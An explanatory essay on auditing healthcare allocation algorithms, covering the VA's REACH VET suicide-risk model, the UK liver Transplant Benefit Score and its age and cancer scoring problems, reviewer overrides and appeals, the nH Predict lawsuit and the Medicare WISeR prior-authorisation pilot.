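The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs REACH VET, one of the largest health allocation algorithms with measured effects. It predicts each patient's risk of suicide over the next 30 days. Each month it flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk, about 6,800 people a month in 2021, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. It used 61 predictors, according to slides published by ISCTM, a society for clinical-trial methods. A coordinator passes the names to clinicians, who review each patient's treatment, contact the patient and offer more support, including a written safety plan for a crisis.

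The VA started the programme everywhere in 2017, so there was no randomised comparison. In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, VA researchers and colleagues (McCarthy, Cooper et al., 2021) used a triple difference. They ran the algorithm on records from 2014 and 2015 to find the patients it would have flagged before the programme existed. They also looked at patients ranked just below the flagged ones, between the top 0.3% and the top 0.1%, both before and after the programme began. The table shows how the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt changed from the six months before they entered their risk tier to the six months after.

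| | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15, no programme | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| 2017–18, programme running | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |
| Estimated effect | | | −2 points |

A simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the programme with all 10 points. Seven of those points had appeared in 2014–15 without the programme, because a recent attempt helps put people on the list and their outcomes then regress to the mean. Subtracting the change in the next tier removes the effect of any general change in care for high-risk patients between the two periods.

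Adjusting for age and sex increased the estimate from 2 points to 5 (95% confidence interval 3 to 6). The change is surprisingly large given how little the groups differed in age and sex, so anyone who cites the 5-point figure should also give the 2-point one. Flagged patients also completed 0.3 more outpatient appointments in six months and had slightly fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits. Among those without a recent safety plan, the adjusted chance of getting one rose by 8 points.

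The triple difference assumes that, without the programme, the gap between the two tiers' changes would have stayed the same. McCarthy and colleagues checked earlier periods and found that small trends remained for most outcomes, which could account for part of a 2-point effect. The estimate could also understate the benefit, because staff who watch patients more closely may record attempts that they would otherwise have missed.

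The evaluation found no effect on deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed more patients for longer and also found no effect. The suicide rate over 24 months was 0.92 times the expected rate (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.24), so the true rate could be about a third lower than expected or almost a quarter higher. Suicide is so rare that detecting a 10% difference over a year would require about 1.4 million patients. After more than four years of data, it is still unknown whether the programme achieves its goal of preventing suicide.

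Critics of REACH VET have focused on its inputs. An investigation by The Fuller Project, in The Markup's *VA Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm to Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024), found that the model prioritized White men and left out military sexual trauma. VA officials said they had considered that variable, along with hundreds of others, and decided against it. Disabled American Veterans, a charity, urged the VA to add it. Government Executive (2024) reported that about one in three women and one in 50 men have told a VA clinician that they experienced such trauma.

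The VA launched a revised model in 2025. It adds military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence and drops race and ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). Government Executive (2025) reported that an official told lawmakers the aim was to keep the model good at identifying the veterans at highest risk.

The criticism was reasonable, but a list of inputs can't show whether the old model was unfair to women. An auditor would test this by comparing predicted and actual suicide rates for women and men near the cut-off, and the share of each group's suicides that the model had flagged. Dropping race could make the ranking more or less accurate. If White men die by suicide more often than other patients with the same records, the old model's higher risk estimates for them were justified, and the new model may rank some of them too low.

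Accuracy is poor in any case. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* reports that 0.05% of the patients the old model selected died by suicide, and that these patients accounted for only 1.9% of suicide deaths. With places for one patient in 1,000, the model still identified about 19 times as many of these deaths as a lottery would. No ranking with so few places could reach most of the people who will die.

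Neither the critics nor the VA has addressed who benefits. The main estimates combine women and men, and women made up only 7% of those flagged. Dent and colleagues suggest that the programme may work less well for men, or for people who use more lethal methods, and call for further research on both. The published effects also come from patients selected by the old model. The new model selects different people, so it needs its own evaluation.

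The VA flags the patients with the top 0.1% of scores at each of 141 administrative sites, so a score that qualifies a patient for extra help at one site may be too low at another. With little extra effort, the VA could compare patients with equal scores who fall on either side of their local cut-offs to learn whether the programme helps patients near the cut-off. The comparison would require care because the sites also differ in other ways.

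### When it is fair to draw lots

Many clinicians dislike leaving a patient's care to chance, and sometimes they are right. If one patient will die this week without a liver and another can wait a year, choosing between them by lottery would be indefensible, and transplant schemes rely on survival predictions instead. It would also be wrong to withhold a treatment that already works and isn't scarce just to measure its effect again.

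A care programme with too few places is different because a random draw doesn't increase the number of patients turned away. Joan's network will turn away about 9,700 of its 10,000 patients whatever rule it uses. When two patients have equal claims to a place, a draw gives them equal chances. Choosing another way, for example by who answered the phone first or by a meaningless fraction of a point in their scores, favours one of them for no good reason.

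The argument depends on which claims count as equal. Few people would say that a predicted risk of 34% gives someone a stronger claim than 32%, given the errors in any such model. But they would disagree about P and Q, because someone who thinks the sickest people should come first, even when help does little for them, will object to a draw between the two types. Sharma and Wilder accept that their comparison doesn't apply to people who value helping the vulnerable for its own sake. The network's board should therefore decide with patients, before any draw, which differences in score give someone a stronger claim.

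The network could still use a lottery when some patients have stronger claims than others, for example by giving higher scorers a 70% chance and lower scorers a 30% chance. As long as it records the chances and none of them is zero, the doubly robust formula corrects for the unequal chances, and the auditor can estimate the benefit for both groups.

Consent is a harder practical question. In Camden, recruiters asked each patient in hospital, and 809 of the 1,442 eligible people agreed. The programme might have had a different effect on those who refused or could not be reached. The Welsh researchers randomised whole practices, used anonymised records and put up posters telling patients how to opt out. This brought in nearly everyone, but many of them never saw a poster. Enrolling patients this way seems acceptable for a tool that changes whom a doctor phones, but much less so for one that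 decides who gets a ventilator.

Going without a test harms patients too. Between 2014 and 2017, NHS England committed £480 million to pay general practices to find and manage patients at high risk of emergency admission, mostly with tools like PRISM. More than 95% of practices took part. Snooks and colleagues report that a national evaluation was planned but never happened. Having practices start at different times, in random order, would have cost very little compared with the £480 million.

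## A worked audit of the UK liver transplant score

The UK's liver scheme tries to rank patients by benefit, whereas most of the algorithms discussed so far rank them by risk or illness. When a liver becomes available, software estimates how much longer each waiting patient would live with that liver than without a transplant. This difference is called the Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. NHS Blood and Transplant counted 781 people on the liver waiting list in its annual report for 2024/25. Outside researchers, patient groups and the operator have all examined the score since its launch in March 2018, so most steps of an audit can be shown with real numbers.

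### The goal and the formula

NHS Blood and Transplant's web page *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives two goals, which are to gain more years of life from transplanted livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. These goals can conflict. Suppose a 65-year-old will probably die within months without a transplant, while an equally suitable 30-year-old could wait two years but has decades to gain. Giving the liver to the 65-year-old would do more to prevent deaths on the waiting list but may gain fewer years of life.

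Under the old scheme, transplant centres usually gave livers to their sickest patient. The new score compares two predictions for every patient in the country who could use the liver:

$$\text{TBS}=\int_0^{5\text{ years}} S_1(t)\,dt-\int_0^{5\text{ years}} S_0(t)\,dt$$

$S_1(t)$ is the patient's predicted chance of being alive at time $t$ with this liver, and $S_0(t)$ is the chance without a transplant. Each integral adds up these chances day by day, which gives the number of days the patient can expect to be alive during the next five years, up to a maximum of 1,826. A patient who can expect 1,600 days with the liver and 600 without it scores 1,000.

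NHS Blood and Transplant's launch slides, *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, describe a score with 21 patient variables and 7 donor variables. The variables include age, type of liver disease, blood tests and the size of any tumour. Statisticians fitted separate models for patients with and without liver cancer. To model survival on the waiting list, they had 3,859 registrations without cancer, from 2006 to 2012, and only 660 with cancer, from 2009 to 2012.

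NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), which sets out the current rules, lists 16 patient and 6 donor characteristics. The list still includes creatinine but no longer includes sex, which was in the launch models. The score may therefore understate how ill women are, as the older American MELD score did. An auditor should compare predicted and actual deaths on the UK waiting list separately for women and men.

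The score decides only some transplants. Patients with sudden liver failure and several other groups come first. Livers from donors who died after their heart stopped go to transplant centres, which choose the recipient. When a liver from a brain-dead adult donor reaches the ordinary adult list, there is a 10% chance that the software will send it to patients with certain rarer conditions, who are ranked by waiting time. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, a monitoring report from October 2025, counts 6,623 deceased-donor transplants, of which 2,389 (roughly 36%) were allocated through the score. An audit of the score alone therefore can't show whether a group gets its share of livers overall.

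### Equal illness, unequal scores

Much of the outside scrutiny came from a small group of researchers, who first questioned the scores of cancer patients in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023). In 2024 they and several colleagues published a modelling study of age. They started with 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the transplant unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to join the waiting list. The researchers combined these patients' ages and blood tests with representative synthetic data, then calculated the score's prediction for each patient.

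| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

UKELD, the British measure of severity based on blood tests, did not differ between the age groups, and neither did two versions of the MELD score used abroad. Yet three-quarters of the older patients had a transplant score above 1,116, while three-quarters of the younger ones scored below 1,095. Some older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer while their disease was still too mild to meet the minimum criteria for a transplant. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to reach such a score.

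Subtracting the medians gives a gain of 712 days for the younger group (1,573 − 861) and 1,336 days for the older group (1,599 − 263). Of the 624-day difference between the groups, 598 days come from predicted survival without a transplant and only 26 from survival with one. With a transplant, most people in both groups survive nearly to the end of the five years the formula covers. The model of survival after a transplant therefore hardly affects how the two groups rank, so the score mostly measures need, although it was designed to measure benefit.

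Narayanan, Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* and blame the choice of target. If the goal is years of life, this is label bias, because the five-year limit leaves out more of the benefit for a 30-year-old than for a 65-year-old. A small difference in later benefit would be enough to change the order. The two groups would benefit equally if a transplant gave the younger one about 1.7 more years of life after the fifth year than it gave the older one.

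The argument is much weaker if the goal is fewer deaths on the waiting list. If the predictions of 263 and 861 days are right, the older patients are in more immediate danger and should usually go first. The charge of age bias therefore depends on which of the scheme's two official goals takes priority and on whether the waiting-list predictions are reliable.

The developers chose five years because data for longer periods weren't readily available. A patient group objected in 2015, three years before launch, that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". Lack of data is a poor excuse now, because people who had transplants between 2006 and 2012 could have at least 13 years of follow-up. Statisticians could use it to rank the same patients over five, ten and fifteen years and count how many offers would go to different people. A long enough period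 might leave people in their sixties with very few offers, so the operator would still have to decide, with the public, how to balance years of life against deaths.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest three remedies: better data, a constraint that keeps recipients' ages close to what society thinks right, or removing age from the score. They like removing age least. Without age, the two groups in the table would score about the same, but if older people do die sooner at the same UKELD, more of them would die waiting.

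The study covers patients from only one unit, uses some synthetic data, and shows how the formula scores people rather than who received livers. It is still strong evidence on the narrower question of whether age changes the score of equally ill patients.

### What invented patients revealed about cancer

An auditor with a formula, or only a calculator that reproduces it, can compare thousands of pairs of invented patients who differ in one fact. If the patients' combinations of age and blood results occur in real life, the comparison shows which facts move people up or down the list. Clinicians can then look for changes in position that make no medical sense.

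According to Narayanan and colleagues, the Edinburgh researchers' letter reported that the score predicted a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than the same patient without cancer. Longer predicted survival on the list means a smaller predicted benefit from a transplant, so cancer moved patients down the list.

Reading the coefficients would not have exposed this, because neither model contains a coefficient for having cancer. Survival models of this type have two parts:

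$$S_0(t)=B(t)^{\exp(\beta x)}$$

$B(t)$ is the survival curve of a reference patient, $x$ is the inputs for the patient being scored, and $\beta$ is the coefficients, which raise or lower that patient's predicted survival relative to the reference. Patients with and without cancer have different reference curves and different coefficients.

Suppose the reference patient has a 60% chance of surviving a year in the non-cancer model and an 85% chance in the cancer model. A large tumour raises the exponent from 1 to 1.5, which lowers the 85% to 78% (0.85 to the power of 1.5). A doctor would expect this drop, because a larger tumour means a shorter life. But changing the patient's record from "no cancer" to "large tumour" also switches them to the cancer model, so their predicted survival rises from 60% to 78%.

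The launch slides show that NHS Blood and Transplant had used the same method on a small scale. It varied the type of liver disease for an otherwise identical patient, then tumour size for a cancer patient and the donor's body mass index for a third. The slides don't show a patient switching between the two models, which is where the fault was. When a score combines several models, the simulated patients should include pairs that differ only in which model applies to them.

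Because of the fault, the score rarely allocated livers to cancer patients in the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2020), a paper for its Liver Advisory Group, records that the operator's monitoring committee was already concerned about the number of offers to patients with the most common liver cancer. The revised models arrived in October 2022.

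Simulation can show that a result is surprising but not that it is wrong. A reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues cites a published reply to the letter. The reply argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after early transplants because the cancer comes back, so part of their lower priority could have been justified. To find out how much, the auditor has to compare the predictions with what happened to real patients, which is difficult on a waiting list.

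### Patients who leave the list

A model of survival without a transplant is fitted to data from people on the waiting list, many of whom soon leave it. Of the 927 adults who joined the ordinary list in 2023/24, 569 had a transplant within a year. Another 75 died or were removed because they had deteriorated, and 45 left for other reasons. Nobody can observe how long the 569 would have lived without a transplant.

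Statisticians usually handle this by censoring, which means they count each patient until the day that patient leaves and assume that those who left would have fared like similar patients who stayed. That assumption is doubtful on a transplant list, because severe illness leads doctors to remove some patients and transplant others.

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with liver tumours, doctors remove 20 from the waiting list during one year because their tumours have grown too large for a transplant to help. Of those 20, 15 die before the year ends. Of the 80 who stay on the list, eight die. The true death rate is 23%, but the waiting-list records contain only the eight deaths, and an analysis with ordinary censoring would put the risk at about 9%. Counting every removal as a death would give 28%, which is too high because five of the removed patients are still alive.

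Transplants can distort the data in the same direction. The original models used records from before 2013, when centres generally gave livers to their sickest patients. If surgeons were especially quick to transplant young people who suddenly got worse, few young people would have died on the list, and the model would have underestimated their risk of dying without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues cite a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. It is unknown whether a similar effect explains part of the 861 days. According to the modelling study, biases in waiting-list data might make the predicted benefits inaccurate.

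The best way to handle patients removed from the waiting list is to link the list to national death records, so that the auditor can see whether and when they died. If that isn't possible, the auditor can fit the model twice, once with ordinary censoring and once counting removals for deterioration as deaths, and check whether different patients rank highest.

Linking records doesn't help with patients who had transplants, but the scheme's random draw might. When the software sends a liver to the list for rarer conditions, the patient with the highest benefit score misses an offer by chance, not because a doctor thought they could wait. This happened with 491 livers over the 90 months. Comparing those patients' deaths with the model's predictions would be a fair test of its short-term accuracy in the people who matter most to the ranking. It would be a poor test of its long-term predictions,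 since many of them probably had another offer soon afterwards.

### The evidence in the scheme's favour

The strongest defence of the score is that fewer people died waiting. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024), compared national records from before and after the launch. In the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, survival after joining the list improved, and survival after a transplant did not get worse. During that time the score guided the offers of 68% of the livers from brain-dead donors to the patients it covers. The modelling study also reports that short-term deaths on the list fell and that death rates became equal across the age range, even as more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones. Equal death rates make the system fairer if you think age shouldn't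 affect the chance of dying on the list.

It is less clear that ranking by benefit caused the improvement, because the launch also replaced local offers with national ones, so a very sick patient in one city could now receive a liver from another. Before choosing the score, NHS Blood and Transplant simulated four allocation rules on 1,287 registrations and 629 donors from 2013.

| Rule | Died or removed as too ill | Years of life |
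|---|---|---|
| Existing scheme | 93 | 4,581 |
| Shortest predicted survival without a transplant first | 48 | 5,187 |
| Longest predicted survival after a transplant first | 95 | 4,779 |
| Largest benefit first | 48 | 5,262 |

Ranking by need alone would have prevented as many deaths as ranking by benefit and achieved 89% of the gain in years of life (606 of 681). The 75-year difference is about three weeks per patient. According to the slides for staff, the new scheme could save 45 more lives a year, but the simulation allocated livers from both kinds of deceased donor, and the score has only ever ranked patients for one kind.

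Critics sometimes overstated their case on age. A liver specialist told the *Financial Times* that people under 45 could never score high enough for priority, however ill they were. In a statement that Narayanan and colleagues added to their essay, NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score over three financial years. Another 285 in that age group had transplants by other routes.

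So young people could get a liver through the score. The figure doesn't show that the score was fair to them, because it has no denominator. An auditor would want to know how many people aged 17 to 39 were waiting, how ill they were, and what share of equally ill people over 60 got an offer. An auditor would also want to know how far centres use the livers they control to compensate for the score's effect on young patients. About two-thirds of the young recipients got their livers by another route. If a much smaller share of older recipients did, surgeons may be correcting for the algorithm.

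### What monitoring has caught

The 90-month report covers who joins the list, what has happened to them after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, how many offers each stage of the scheme produces, and how many recipients survive for 90 days and for a year. It also breaks many results down by age and type of disease. Its figures provide a useful check on the random draw, which sent 491 of 4,910 livers to the list for rarer conditions, exactly the intended 10%.

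The counts in the report allow a longer before-and-after comparison. The table shows outcomes one year after adults joined the ordinary list. The remaining few per cent in each row left the list for other reasons.

| Joined the list | Patients | Transplanted | Died or removed as too ill | Still on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 to March 2017 | 2,808 | 67.4% | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| March 2018 to March 2020 | 1,964 | 71.7% | 7.1% | 17.3% |
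| March 2020 to March 2021 | 825 | 61.5% | 11.5% | 20.2% |
| March 2021 to March 2024 | 2,981 | 60.0% | 8.7% | 25.8% |

The last row is better evidence for the score than the first two years. Those years look best, but more patients had transplants then, which would have reduced deaths under almost any ranking. In the last row, a smaller share of patients had a transplant within a year than before the launch, yet fewer died or became too ill. We would expect this if livers were reaching the people in most danger, but it could also happen if doctors were listing patients earlier or treating them better while they waited.

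The advantage fades with time. Two years after joining, 12.9% of patients from the two earliest years had died or become too ill, compared with 11.6% of those who joined between March 2021 and March 2023. This difference could easily be due to chance. Some of the deaths that the scheme appears to prevent in the first year may simply happen later, among the growing number of people still waiting.

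These figures also can't show whether the score achieves its goal of gaining years of life. The report follows recipients for one year, while the score predicts survival over five years and the benefit to a young patient may last for decades. For patients aged 17 to 24, more than half of the quarterly one-year results are based on fewer than five people, so the report advises caution in interpreting them. Combining several years of results would give a usable estimate for this age group, which has the most at stake in the argument over age.

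Anyone using such a report should recalculate its percentages from the counts. The report's text puts the share of patients who died or became too ill within six months of joining the list in 2024/25 at 8%, but its table shows 51 of 933, or 5%.

The report also describes a software failure. When NHS Blood and Transplant introduced updated kidney and pancreas schemes on 11 September 2019, the update also made an unexpected and untested change to the liver scheme. The change altered how many patients appeared as named candidates when the software matched a liver. NHS Blood and Transplant removed it eight days later. At the scheme's average rate, about 18 livers from brain-dead donors would have come up for offer in that time.

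An ordinary software test could have caught this, though no analysis of fairness would have. In such a test, the operator keeps a fixed set of past donors and invented patients, runs them through the system before any update goes live, and investigates every unintended change in the rankings. The test has to cover every organ scheme on the shared system, because here the liver scheme went wrong during an update to two others.

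Other changes were deliberate. The Liver Advisory Group had agreed to update the models regularly because the originals dated from 2014, but the first full update took effect on 4 October 2022, four and a half years after the launch. On 23 May 2023, the operator set the effect of being in hospital to zero in the models for patients without cancer, although the variable had been statistically significant. One possible objection to the variable is that hospitals differ in whom they admit, so equally ill patients could get different scores. The 2025 rules still list it as an input.

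Even a good model gives the wrong score if its inputs are out of date. Centres must send new results for each patient at least every three months, and NHS Blood and Transplant regularly checks whether they do, including in *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* (2025). A patient who gets worse the week after an update could spend almost three months with a score that is too low. An auditor could measure how old the results are on the day of each offer, by centre and by patient age.

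### The review of 2025 and the patients' part in it

NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review of the whole scheme and asked patients to contribute. In March 2025, the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited people who had received or were waiting for a transplant to send in their views. A month later, seven patient organisations published a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), which 103 people signed in a week. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in people in their twenties or thirties.

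The organisations accepted that fewer people were dying on the list. They asked for an independent review of the algorithm, reconsideration of age and the five-year limit, and an answer on whether the 2022 update had helped cancer patients. They also asked that the scheme take account of quality of life. One patient, who received a liver at 39 after waiting more than three years, described being too ill to do anything except nap on the sofa. After two years of waiting, another person had made plans to end their life. The score is made up of days alive, so it does not include either person's suffering, and no statistical check of the score would have detected that suffering.

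At two webinars on 23 September, the operator presented draft recommendations to patients, their families and the families of donors. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's reply to draft 11.2, sets out what that draft proposed:

- The new scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable.
- A score based on need should replace the present calculation, and should include quality of life and clinical factors that UKELD leaves out.
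- Patients should have a way to appeal against their priority, starting immediately.
- Patients and doctors should have a tool for calculating scores.
- One system should cover cancer and the rarer conditions, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses.

The 2013 simulation suggests that allocating livers by need would sacrifice little, but it defined "need" as predicted survival without a transplant, using a model that included age. The same prediction separates the two age groups in the modelling study. If the new scheme dropped the subtraction but kept the model, younger patients would be hardly any better off. The new scheme's effect depends heavily on what "unadjusted" turns out to mean and on whether the designers correct the waiting-list data first.

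Quality of life will be difficult to measure too. According to the draft, there were no validated tools for this setting. If patients' own answers affect their place in the queue, some will learn which answers help, and others will play down their symptoms out of habit. Before using such a measure, the operator should check whether equally ill people from different groups answer it the same way.

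The calculator would be the easiest proposal to carry out and perhaps the most useful to outsiders. A surgeon critical of the score had already built an unofficial one, which let a 31-year-old patient see how age affected the result. An official version would let any researcher run the invented-patient tests described above.

PSC Support also asked the operator to let centres keep choosing recipients for the livers they control until a new scheme has proved fair. Some doctors have used those livers to help patients with PSC who wait a long time under the score. The charity was worried about delay too because, according to the draft, changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made.

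Patients have had less say in decisions than in consultations. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* gives votes on the Liver Advisory Group to clinicians from the transplant centres and a representative for children, and lists no seat for a patient. But according to Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, all the organ advisory groups now have patient partners and can't make decisions at a meeting without them. Manas mentions their attendance but not whether they can vote.

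According to the same bulletin, the review was complete, and Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe co-wrote the 2023 letter about cancer, and Mumford heads the operator's transplant statistics. Work on the likely effects of the recommendations was already under way in November 2025, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). No replacement score seems to have been publicly announced by early December 2026.

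## Auditing the people and appeals around the score

A surgeon can decline a liver for the patient whom the Transplant Benefit Score ranks first, and most allocation algorithms leave people similar discretion. Staff accept or change the recommendation, patients accept or decline the service, and some of those who are denied it appeal. These choices can introduce bias into the outcome of a fair ranking or offset the bias in an unfair one.

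### Logging what happens after the score

The data request already covers scores, overrides, appeals and services. The auditor also needs the algorithm's recommendation in each case, the reviewer's name and the time the reviewer spent. Many operators keep only the final decision, so nobody can tell whether the reviewer changed the algorithm's recommendation.

The final service needs its own entry because approval doesn't guarantee treatment. In an American pilot of AI-assisted approvals, doctors in Arizona got permission for treatments but were then denied payment because of a billing mismatch, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. A doctor in New Jersey told KFF Health News, in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, that one patient's back procedure was approved only after the patient had gone to hospital for more expensive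 care. The operator's statistics would count both cases as approvals.

Override rates by group are easy to calculate but hard to interpret. Suppose an insurer's algorithm recommends denying 200 requests from group A and 200 from group B, and reviewers approve 30 of A's anyway but only 10 of B's. The reviewers may favour A, or the algorithm may make more mistakes about A's patients. The auditor can ask independent clinicians to read all 400 files without seeing the earlier decisions. If they would approve 40 requests in each group, including all those the reviewers approved, the algorithm was equally wrong about both groups, but the reviewers corrected 75% of its mistakes in A and only 25% in B. If the clinicians would approve only the same 30 and 10, the reviewers caught every mistake, and the algorithm made three times as many in A. The auditor should repeat the exercise for requests that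 the algorithm recommends approving and a reviewer denies.

Unequal uptake can undo a fair ranking in the same way. Nurses in Joan Pratt's network made 352 offers to fill 300 places. Suppose 276 of 312 English speakers accepted (88%), compared with 24 of 40 other patients (60%). The log should separate patients who declined from those the nurses never reached, because only the first group made a choice, though perhaps after a poor explanation. If a patient missed two calls in a language they don't speak, an interpreter might fix that within a week.

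### What appeals can and can't reveal

People rarely appeal against their position in a ranking, and British liver patients had no formal way to do so when the 2025 review proposed one. Appeals are more common where an insurer or agency denies a specific request, and operators often cite appeals as evidence that a system works.

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests. Patients appeal against 100 of the denials and win 80 of the appeals. It is tempting to conclude that 80% of the denials were wrong, or that only 8% were. If the appeal decisions are correct, the true share lies between

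$$\frac{80}{1{,}000}=8\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{80+900}{1{,}000}=98\%$$

The lower figure assumes that all 900 unappealed denials were right, and the higher one assumes that they were all wrong. The 80% success rate can't narrow the range because people who appeal aren't typical. They may have unusually strong cases, or a doctor's office with a full-time employee for paperwork. People who don't appeal may be too ill to do so, or may not know that they can.

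Reading a random sample of the other 900 files narrows the range quickly. If independent clinicians read 100 and find 15 wrong denials, the best estimate for all 1,000 is

$$\frac{80+900\times0.15}{1{,}000}=21.5\%$$

The 95% interval runs from about 15% to 28%. If the clinicians read 300 files and found the same share of errors, it would narrow to about 18% to 25%. The clinicians should not know how the insurer decided each case, so the auditor should mix in some approved requests. The sample also has to include enough people from each group, because a group that rarely appeals will produce few reversals however badly the system treats it.

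Some appeals succeed only because a doctor adds a missing document. If that explains 50 of the 80 reversals, only 30 of those denials were wrong given the documents the reviewer had, although all 80 patients qualified for the care. The auditor should report the two groups separately, because the 30 suggest poor reviewing, while the 50 may mean that the form asks for the wrong things.

### nH Predict and care after hospital

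nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that Optum acquired in 2020, and UnitedHealth uses it in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. The families of two members who had died sued in 2023. They allege that the tool overrides doctors' judgement and led the insurer to stop paying for necessary care too early, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

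Their complaint also alleged that patients won more than 90% of appeals, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. If so few appealed, the famous 90% figure is almost useless as an error rate, because anything from about 0.2% to nearly 100% of denials could have been wrong.

UnitedHealth says the case rests on a "faulty premise" because it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota left that question for later in its *Order* (2026) of 9 March. The surviving claims, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, depend on whether the insurer kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. Either side could therefore win whether or not the tool's predictions are accurate.

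The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it can't be attributed to the algorithm alone, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures.

The judge ordered the insurer to hand over much of what an auditor would want, including its policies since 2017, documents on the tool's purpose and whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions, and the papers of the internal board that oversees AI. The insurer must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend when care should end. Those records could show whether staff had a reason to keep their recommendations close to the tool's prediction.

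The insurer does not have to produce the tool's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines. It can also withhold its documents on compliance with accepted medical standards, because the judge found the request for them too broad. The lawsuit may therefore establish who made the decisions but not whether they were right.

An auditor could learn more by comparing nH Predict's forecast date for each patient with the date payment stopped. Close agreement alone would not show that doctors deferred to the forecast, since an accurate forecast would also produce it. Better evidence would come from patients who had a fall or an infection after the forecast. If their payment still stopped on the forecast date, a doctor probably did not weigh the new facts.

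The case is moving slowly. The same court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to name experts to support their request to represent all affected members. In August the two sides were still disputing whether the insurer could add a defence more than a year after the deadline, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

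### WISeR

In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors in these states need advance approval for certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain, if they want assurance that Medicare will pay. A private company in each state reviews the requests with the help of AI.

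The companies earn their money from denials. CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology* bases each payment on the treatment's average cost in the region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's quality score. A company earns nothing for a denial if a doctor gets it overturned by resubmitting the request or appealing. A low quality score cuts the payment by only 5 to 10%, according to records published in autumn 2026 by the EFF, the digital-rights group that sued for them.

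The invented insurer's figures show how weak this protection could be. Suppose the company earns $100 for each denial. Of its 1,000 denials, 215 are wrong, and doctors overturn 80. The company is paid for the other 920 and, after the maximum 10% penalty, receives $82,800. If it had made only the 785 correct denials, it would have earned $78,500 without a penalty. The calculation leaves out the cost of handling appeals and the risk of losing the contract. The risk of losing the contract is probably the stronger deterrent.

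In its defence, CMS (2025) says that licensed clinicians, "not machines", make the final decision to deny, and that Medicare's coverage rules have not changed. It promises to audit the companies' decisions, according to a question-and-answer sheet published by Warren County, New Jersey. The agency also has a reasonable case for checking these treatments. BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* cites an official estimate that Medicare spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with minimal benefit. If many requests are for useless care, a high denial rate may mean the programme is working.

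The first study of outcomes compared the six states with the rest of the country. According to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer steroid injections than expected in the first six months, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments. The gap narrowed after the first three months. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, notes that the data were not limited to Medicare patients, so use may have fallen more among the people the pilot covers. The study's lead author said the team can't yet tell whether the care patients didn't receive was wasteful or necessary.

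Some of the fall may come from doctors who stopped requesting the treatment. Their patients have no denial or appeal, so even a complete log of requests would omit them. For each group, an auditor should compare the number of requests with the number of treatments in earlier years, then read the notes of some patients who would probably have had the treatment before the pilot.

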